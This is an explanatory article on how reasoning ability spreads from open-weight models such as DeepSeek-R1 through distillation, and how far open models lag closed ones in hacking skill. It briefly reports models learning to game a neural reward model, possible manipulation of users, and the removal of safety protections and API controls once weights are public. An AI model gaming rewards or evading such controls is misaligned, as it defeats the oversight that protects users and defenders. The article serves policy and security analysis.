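# Distillation cascades from open-weight reasoning models and the cyber lag

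## What a distillation cascade is and what the cyber lag measures

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the output of another. In a distillation cascade, developers train models on the output of an openly published one, then train further models on the output of some of those. This matters for computer security because the companies with the strongest models limit who may use the models' hacking skills. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED story, reports that these limits are meant to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before the same skills spread. The cyber lag is the delay before somebody publishes a model with comparable hacking skills that anyone can download, and how much time defenders get depends on it.

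A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's products or its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Open source requires more than open weights. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights but not its training data.

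While a developer runs the model, it can screen requests with classifiers (programs that flag dangerous ones), check customers' identities, monitor traffic and ban accounts. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses such API controls once the weights are public, because people can copy the file and run it unmonitored. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. Defenders also use open-weight models. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

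A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and can include false starts, checks and changes of method. Writing out the working improves the model's answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and the company's reasoning model o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

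Developers add most of this skill in post-training, the stage after a model's long initial training on general text. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with finished responses, and adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token of those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can be based on whether the final answer is correct for mathematics, or whether the program passes a set of tests for code.

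Reinforcement learning therefore needs only a great many attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs worked solutions. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeek-R1* that solutions written by people often leave out the reflecting and checking. A reasoning model's traces include these steps, so they can be used to train another model. In trace distillation, a teacher model solves problems, someone records its traces and answers, and a student model learns to predict them token by token. The many attempts needed to find good habits of reasoning are made only once, in training the teacher.

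### Why DeepSeek-R1 made cascades easy

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it deliberately limited what other models could learn from it by showing users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor an unaltered trace for signs of trouble, such as manipulation of the user. "Competitive advantage" is vague, but Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other models training on reasoning work it had paid for. This is one programmer's interpretation, though a plausible one.

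DeepSeek did the opposite four months later. On 20 January, DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, claimed performance on par with o1, and released the weights under the MIT licence, a standard licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use. It also invited readers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" According to the longer press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek dropped its own earlier licence because non-standard terms made extra work for developers. It also rewrote the user agreement for its online service so that customers could train other models on the outputs without downloading the weights. The API gave customers the trace as well as the answer.

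Each of these choices removed a different obstacle. The visible traces supplied the training text, and the licence resolved the legal doubts that would have made some firms hesitate. Once the weights were released, DeepSeek could not reverse its decision, because banning accounts or changing the terms does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

R1's low price also helped. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 and $60 for o1. At R1's rate, generating 10,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $219.

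The risk was no secret to the developers. Guo and colleagues write that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections.

### Three links

The process of open models catching up has at least three parts, which run at different speeds and for different reasons.

**From closed models to the first strong open one.** Guo and colleagues state that R1's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages held many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They deny adding such text on purpose in the last phase of pre-training. They attribute R1's reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Outsiders cannot confirm any of this while the data stay private. The step from closed to open models can therefore involve copying or independently working out a known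 idea, and the mix probably differs from one model to the next.

**From that model to other open models.** Any developer can collect the teacher's traces, train its own model on them and publish the result, without needing permission or hiding what it has done. DeepSeek itself released six such students alongside R1, four based on versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. Distilling an open teacher increases the number of strong open models, but it can't make the first one arrive sooner, because the teacher must already exist.

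**From large open models to small ones.** R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's students range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the smaller ones fit on such a card. The students lose some of R1's capability. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's o1, but that the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students matched o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

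The six students involved the last two transitions at once, from DeepSeek's model to other model families and from large models to small ones. The two don't have to happen together, since a developer can also use an open teacher's traces to improve a model too large to run on a desktop computer.

### How to measure the lag

The definition is a subtraction:

lag = D − T

D is the release date of the open-weight model, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test. A chart by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to a general index of ability. For the cyber lag the test is one of hacking skill. An invented example:

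| Model | Release | Score on a cyber test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | January | 50 | – |
| Closed model B | May | 70 | – |
| Large open model | July | 50 | 6 months |
| Small open model, runs on one gaming card | January of the next year | 50 | 12 months |

The large open model comes out in July with the score that closed model A had in January, so its lag is six months. By July, the best closed model scores 70. The six-month lag does not predict how long an open model will take to reach 70, which is unknown.

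The lag is also sensitive to small differences in score. If the large open model had scored 51, the first closed model at or above its level would have been B, and that one point would have cut the lag from six months to two. Evaluators therefore have to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as level. AISI pairs models that perform comparably. For each day in its index of general capability, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model counts as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. This gave an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the same data gave six months.

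Epoch AI's daily count includes the growth in the lag between open-model releases, which a release-day figure leaves out. If no other open model appears in the invented example until October, the best downloadable model will be nearly nine months behind by late September. The lag measured on release day is therefore the lowest it will be until the next release.

The lag also depends on the model and the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. For cyber skill, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open models, and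 Barry found six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These figures are all for the best open models, which are large. Estimates disagree about the lag for models that run on a single gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on an RTX 5090 matched the best closed models from six to twelve months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

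A year later Ahmad Osman, in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, forecast that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large open model from June 2026, would fit on that same card in roughly 18 months, around late 2027. It would have to be a more efficient model, since GLM-5.2's own weights will never fit. On the index that yaroslavvb uses, GLM-5.2 came 3.4 months after the closed model it matched. If Osman is right, the lag to a desktop model at that level of ability will be around twenty months. His number is a guess, which he calls conservative, but the difference between the two lags is too big to leave out of an argument about who can do what.

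Money is probably the smaller part of the difference. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run through a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the large open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a provider could notice what a person does with a large model rented by the token, which isn't possible when the person runs a model on a desktop computer.

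### The claim in three propositions

The security claim at issue is that once one open-weight model reaches frontier coding level, restrictions on access to closed models stop mattering for cyber misuse. It rests on three propositions that can be true or false separately:

1. Traces pass ability on cheaply, so that one strong open model soon becomes many.
2. Coding ability brings cyber ability with it.
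3. API controls lose their force after the first comparable open release.

The claim depends least on cheap copying. If a downloadable model is as good at attacks as the restricted ones, an attacker who can run it doesn't need a distilled copy. Copying extends access by producing versions that run on smaller machines and come from more developers, including some who never agreed to any safety policy.

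The claim depends far more on the link from coding to cyber skill, because it starts from a coding score and ends with a statement about attacks. R1 is little help in judging that link. Guo and colleagues concede that R1 was no huge improvement on its predecessor in software engineering. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that bring in revenue for closed models. The coding score in the claim has been within reach of open models only since the middle of 2026. Even then, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

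The argument about API controls depends almost entirely on the word "comparable". In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the general index that yaroslavvb charts, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 60. If cyber scores had followed the same pattern, restrictions on GPT-5.4 would have lost much of their value against anyone able to run GLM-5.2, while restrictions on Fable 5 would have remained useful until an open model reached 60. On this reading, controls on a given level of skill lose much of their value once an open model reaches that level. People usually make the stronger claim that the controls fail across the board.

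## How DeepSeek-R1's traces were turned into smaller reasoning models

The six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces are the best-documented test of whether traces can pass on ability cheaply. The company first described how it made them in *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, added most of the numbers, mainly in its supplement.

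### Training the teacher

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a program scored them on correctness and on whether the trace and answer followed the required format. DeepSeek did not score these problems with another neural network because it had seen models in training learn to earn high scores from one without solving the problem.

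The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), grades each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the attempt's reward and A is its advantage, which determines how much training raises the probability of the attempt's tokens, or lowers it if A is negative. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so this kind of training can only build on solutions that the model already finds occasionally.

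R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, as Guo and colleagues report. But its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four more stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, rewrote them in a more conversational style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
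2. It ran reinforcement learning on that model, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) to write a large number of solutions, kept the good ones, added general examples, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection of about 800,000.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The result was R1.

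R1's conversational style was largely a product decision. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". People rewrote some of the early traces by hand, a language model rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the results. In the supplement, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vividness of the reasoning mostly reflects their own engineering. The smaller models trained on R1's traces learned this style along with the problem-solving.

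### Making the 800,000 examples

DeepSeek also used the collection from the third stage to train the students. It had sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. When a simple program could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared the solution with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. The programs checked only the final answer or the test results, so a trace with a wrong step could survive if it still reached a correct result.

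The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering, and DeepSeek took part of them from the data it had already used to fine-tune V3. Simple greetings got no trace at all. The whole collection breaks down as follows:

| Domain | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
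| Science, technology and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Multiplying these figures from the supplement gives a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples but 92% of the tokens, because their traces are long.

Creating the fine-tuning data cost much less than training the teacher. DeepSeek reports 5,000 GPU-hours for the data, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. At its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the data cost $10,000 out of a total of $294,000. That total excludes the training of V3-Base, and the cost table has no entry for the student models. At R1's launch price, an outsider would have paid about $9,400 for 4.3 billion tokens from DeepSeek's API, plus the cost of the solutions that failed the check.

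According to the detailed account in the supplement, the reasoning traces used to train the six students came from the checkpoint after the first round of reinforcement learning on the rewritten traces, before the final R1 existed. R1 learned from the same checkpoint's traces but then had more reinforcement learning, which the students did not, so calling them copies of R1 is a simplification. DeepSeek's researchers nevertheless write that R1 generated the 800,000 samples, and The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated this in its report on the release.

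### The training loss

Each student went through the collection two or three times. The quantity that this training reduces, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the teacher's tokens. For one example, let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the tokens that the teacher wrote, trace and answer together. Then

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss when p is 1 and a large amount when p is close to 0.

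Suppose the teacher has just reached an answer and its trace continues with three tokens, "Let", "me" and "check". An untrained student might rate them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Teacher's token | Student's probability | Loss, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Let | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| me | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| check | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Total | | 3.219 |

The total equals −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1), or −ln 0.04. Developers often quote the average per token, which is 1.07 here.

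Most of the loss comes from "check", because this student would probably have written something else after "Let me", such as "answer". A language model computes a raw score for every token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the student gives that token, so training makes the largest corrections where the student is most wrong. The slope has a size of 0.9 for "check" and only 0.2 for "me". If training later raises the probability of "check" to 0.4, the total loss falls to 1.833. A student trained on thousands of traces in which the teacher stops to check its work will learn to do the same.

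The formula also explains much of the difference in compute between distillation and reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, the model had to write every attempt, which could run to 32,768 tokens or more, and got a single score for each one. In distillation, the student writes nothing during training and is corrected on every token of the teacher's text.

One drawback is that the student only learns to continue the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores, avoids this. Another is that the loss weights all tokens equally, so a wrong digit in the final answer counts no more than an unexpected word in the middle of the trace.

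### How well the students did

The table gives DeepSeek's results from January 2025, as the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems.

| Model, January 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
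|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

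DeepSeek's claim that its two largest students matched o1-mini holds in all four columns, but not for competitive programming. Its own model card lists a rating of 1820 for o1-mini on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 1691 for the 32-billion-parameter student and 1633 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Shrinking the model hurt some skills much more than others. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of its score on LiveCodeBench. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o (28.9% against 9.3%) but about half as many LiveCodeBench problems (16.9% against 32.9%). The Decoder thought the student's mathematics results probably reflected the limits of the benchmarks more than the model's ability, which seems right. The two smallest Qwen students also had an advantage in mathematics because DeepSeek built them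 on Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialised in the subject. The coding scores are more relevant to cyber misuse, and the small students look weak on them.

More attempts can recover some of the lost accuracy. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, the 7-billion-parameter student's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, higher than R1's score in a single attempt. This majority voting also raised R1's score, to 86.7%. Voting works when the answer is a number that many attempts can reach, and is harder to apply to a long program.

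Guo and colleagues published scores for the intermediate checkpoint that wrote the traces. It scored 74.0% on AIME, and the 32-billion-parameter student nearly matched it at 72.6%. The student was further behind on GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 70.7%) and LiveCodeBench (57.2% against 63.5%). One plausible reason for the GPQA Diamond gap is that science questions depend on facts stored in the student's parameters, and traces supply few of those facts.

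As a step in training R1, DeepSeek also fine-tuned its own 671-billion-parameter base model on the same collection. That model scored 78.1% on the 2024 AIME, four points above the checkpoint whose outputs it was trained on. DeepSeek had kept only correct solutions, so the examples were better than the checkpoint's average output, which could in principle allow a student model to outperform its teacher. But the 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so four points is about one problem, and on MATH-500 the fine-tuned model scored half a point lower than the checkpoint.

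DeepSeek only fine-tuned the students and left reinforcement learning to others, although its researchers thought it could improve the models substantially. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to the 1.5-billion-parameter student on four GPUs, compared with the 512 DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero. The small budget limited the experiment to six attempts per step and 4,096 tokens per attempt.

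In May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1 and trained another student, this time on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models*, the student scored 76.3% on the 2025 AIME, while Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scored 72.9%. The student again did less well on GPQA.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The students' scores leave open whether a small model needs a teacher at all. It might have learned to reason just as well by its own trial and error. To find out, DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter student, and gave it the R1-Zero treatment: over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, with no teacher. The supplement reports these results:

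| 32-billion-parameter Qwen | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 58.45 |
| Distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 71.55 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every benchmark, by nearly 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning still brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

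DeepSeek gives no GPU-hours for either arm, so the comparison reveals little about how much of the gap more computing would close. The reinforcement-learning arm ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than 5 million attempts. If these averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption), the model wrote over 25 billion tokens, and it had to train on them as well. The distilled model only had to read 4.3 billion tokens two or three times, or about 9 to 13 billion in all. By this rough estimate, the distilled model probably used less computing as well as performing better.

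That calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The checkpoint that generated the traces was 21 times the student's size. It was first trained on solutions from R1-Zero, which took 101,000 GPU-hours to train, and then went through reinforcement learning. A developer without an existing teacher would have to count all of this compute, but one who downloads R1 doesn't, because DeepSeek has already done the training.

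The distilled model's training data also included about 180,000 general examples, while the reinforcement-learning model trained only on mathematics, code and science. The reinforcement-learning model also started without the few thousand rewritten solutions that DeepSeek had found useful in building R1. A 32-billion-parameter model given those solutions first might have done better, and so might a distilled model with reinforcement learning added at the end. DeepSeek's researchers write that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation".

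Small models may be at a disadvantage in reinforcement learning. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. This fits how GRPO works, since a model that never solves a problem gets nothing to learn from. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 7.9%. DeepSeek chose a model released in August 2024, before o1, to make sure it had not already been trained on reasoning traces from the web.

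The French company Mistral ran a similar comparison and found a much smaller difference. Its 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 when it learned from the traces of a larger Mistral model, Magistral-Medium, and 58.91 with reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares the two results and concludes that distillation is a necessary ingredient for strong small models, but a lead of 1.8 points is too small to support the word "necessary". The companies used different models, teachers and training runs, and nobody has isolated which of these explains why the other gap is seven times Mistral's.

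DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't test this, since both arms used a 32-billion-parameter model and neither came near the frontier. But the conclusion is consistent with how DeepSeek worked: it used reinforcement learning to produce new ability in its largest model and distillation to spread that ability to smaller ones.

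### The teachers of 2026

Researchers now have stronger open-weight teachers than the original R1. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, June 2026) used two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI had hidden o1's traces less than two years earlier. The study tested whether students need the teacher's full trace or whether a shorter version is enough.

The method starts much like DeepSeek's. Each teacher answered about 311,000 questions, with repeated tries at the ones it got wrong, and the researchers kept only the traces that ended in a correct answer, about 283,000 per teacher. Two other open models then rewrote the traces, cutting them to 9% to 21% of their original length. The researchers trained four students, from 0.8 billion to about 20 billion parameters, on the full traces and on the shortened ones, and three of them also on the answers alone. They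 used both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a student's parameters, and LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones fixed.

Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student, teacher and training method. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher:

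| Training text | Accuracy with LoRA | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Traces shortened by Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| Traces shortened by Ministral-3-14B | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| Answers only | 78.1% | 55.0% |

The shortened traces cut the number of training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original, made training two to almost eight times faster, and produced students whose reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter. A company that pays for every token its model generates may find these savings worth a loss of three to five points.

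The 55.0% in the last row understates how much a student learns from answers alone. That model hit the 8,192-token limit on 99.9% of the questions, which suggests it had not learned when to stop. The LoRA column is a fairer comparison, and there the gap between full traces and bare answers was eight points. For the 0.8-billion-parameter student, the same gap was about 14 points.

Part of the advantage of full traces may come from having more training tokens. Every student went through its data once, so those given full traces trained on three to eight times as many tokens as those given shortened ones. The researchers controlled for this by cutting full traces off at the length of the shortest rewritten ones, and students trained on the rewritten traces usually did as well or better than those trained on the cut-off ones. They did not give students extra passes through the shortened traces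 to match the token count of the full ones.

Full traces also gave worse results in one subject, mathematics. With full fine-tuning, the Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 70.2% after training on shortened traces and 67.1% after training on full ones, because the version trained on full traces wrote at such length that it often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

The study also shows that training loss reveals little about a student's quality. The 9-billion-parameter student finished with an average loss of 0.314 per token on full traces, so it typically gave the teacher's tokens a probability of about 0.73. When trained on bare answers, it reached a lower loss, 0.289, but performed worse. Griot and colleagues saw a similar reversal with gpt-oss as the teacher, where the larger students reached a lower loss on shortened traces than on full ones but scored worse. Loss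 measures how well a student predicts its own training text, and some texts are easier to predict than others.

Their questions were also quite different from DeepSeek's. Almost 60% of the traces from the Qwen teacher came from one collection of medical exam questions, and most of the rest came from algebra word problems. None of their training sets contained programming tasks, which made up more than a quarter of the examples DeepSeek used to train its student models.

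## What a few hundred dollars bought in Sky-T1 and s1

In January 2025, three small teams each trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on another model's traces and published the data, code and weights. One team put the price, $450, in its headline. Two of the teams used about 17,000 examples and the third used 1,000, compared with the 800,000 DeepSeek had used to train its student models.

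All three started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model with no special training in long reasoning. At first, only Bespoke-Stratos was distilled from R1. Sky-T1 was distilled from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, and the first version of s1 from a closed Google model.

### Sky-T1

NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched its model in a post, *Sky-T1*, that was online by 9 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 eleven days later, so R1 can't have been the model's teacher. The belief that it was may come from the group's academic paper on Sky-T1, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), published the following month. The paper's headline scores are for a different student, which the group trained on R1's traces.

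NovaSky had QwQ solve problems from existing collections and, like DeepSeek, kept only the solutions that passed an automatic check. GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, rewrote the traces in a uniform format. QwQ sometimes put its program in the middle of a response, where the checker missed it. On one collection of programming problems, reformatting raised the measured accuracy from about 25% to more than 90%. The final set held roughly 10,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems and 1,000 science questions and puzzles, which NovaSky rounds to 17,000.

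Three passes through this data took 19 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU at the time. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for its teacher and 40.0% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first release of o1. On LiveCodeBench's medium problems, its score rose from 40.8% to 56.8%, slightly above both its teacher and o1-preview. NovaSky described the model as on par with o1-preview in reasoning and coding. That is fair for mathematics and most of the coding results but not for science, where Sky-T1 scored 56.8% on GPQA Diamond and o1-preview scored 75.2%.

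The team also reported that models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves. An early 32-billion-parameter version, trained on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems alone, had already reached 43.3% on AIME. Adding code cut that to 36.7%, and adding harder problems of both kinds restored the score. NovaSky suspects that mathematics and code call for different styles of reasoning, but the drop was only two problems, so it could also be chance.

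### The same recipe with R1

Two days after R1's release, Bespoke Labs repeated the recipe with R1 as the teacher. *Bespoke-Stratos* reports that generating the traces took an hour and a half. R1's output was tidy enough that the rewriting step was unnecessary.

The new student solved 63.3% of the AIME problems, 20 points more than Sky-T1. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 57.9% to 71.1%, a gain less likely to be due to chance because that test has many more problems. Not all of the improvement can be credited to R1, because Bespoke Labs also replaced NovaSky's answer checker, which had been discarding correct mathematics solutions whenever it failed to find the answer in the text. Using GPT-4o-mini to compare answers raised the share of solutions kept from 25% to 73%.

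Bespoke Labs then compared its model with DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which was trained on 47 times as many examples. In Bespoke's tests, its model scored nearly as high on AIME (63.3% against 66.7%) and on LiveCodeBench overall (71.1% against 72.2%). But the similar overall LiveCodeBench scores masked a large gap on the hard problems, of which Bespoke's model solved 26.2% and DeepSeek's solved 38.2%.

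### s1 and its thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, wanted the simplest method that would work. For *s1*, they collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and sent each one to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned the model's reasoning trace along with its answer.

The s1 team then cut its collection to 1,000 examples. It removed failed and badly formatted responses, then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models, one of them its own base model, could already solve. This left 24,496 questions. The team first picked 384 examples from sources it trusted. A program chose the rest by picking a subject at random and then a question within it, strongly favoring long traces. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the final examples correct, but the team kept the wrong answers because it wanted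 to teach the process of reasoning.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Without any further help, s1 solved 50.0% of the AIME problems.

The team also controlled how long the model thought at run time, using a method it calls budget forcing. A reasoning model writes a marker when it finishes thinking and starts its answer. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts this marker once the trace reaches a set length, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen the thinking, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues thinking. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop, then rereads the question after the added "Wait" and finds the third.

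With budget forcing, s1 solved two more AIME problems, which raised its score to 56.7%. The score levelled off after about six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the apparent relation between thinking time and accuracy comes from cutting the model short, which makes it less accurate. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, since the model may switch back and forth between two answers.

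A week after the release, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and retrained the model on them as s1.1. Adding "Wait" did not improve s1.1's AIME scores. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1.1 is the main reference model of the family, which helps explain why people remember s1 as distilled from R1.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
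|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, NovaSky's test | – | – | 16.7 | 76.2 | 45.5 |
| Base model, s1 team's test | – | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| s1, no budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1, no budget forcing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |

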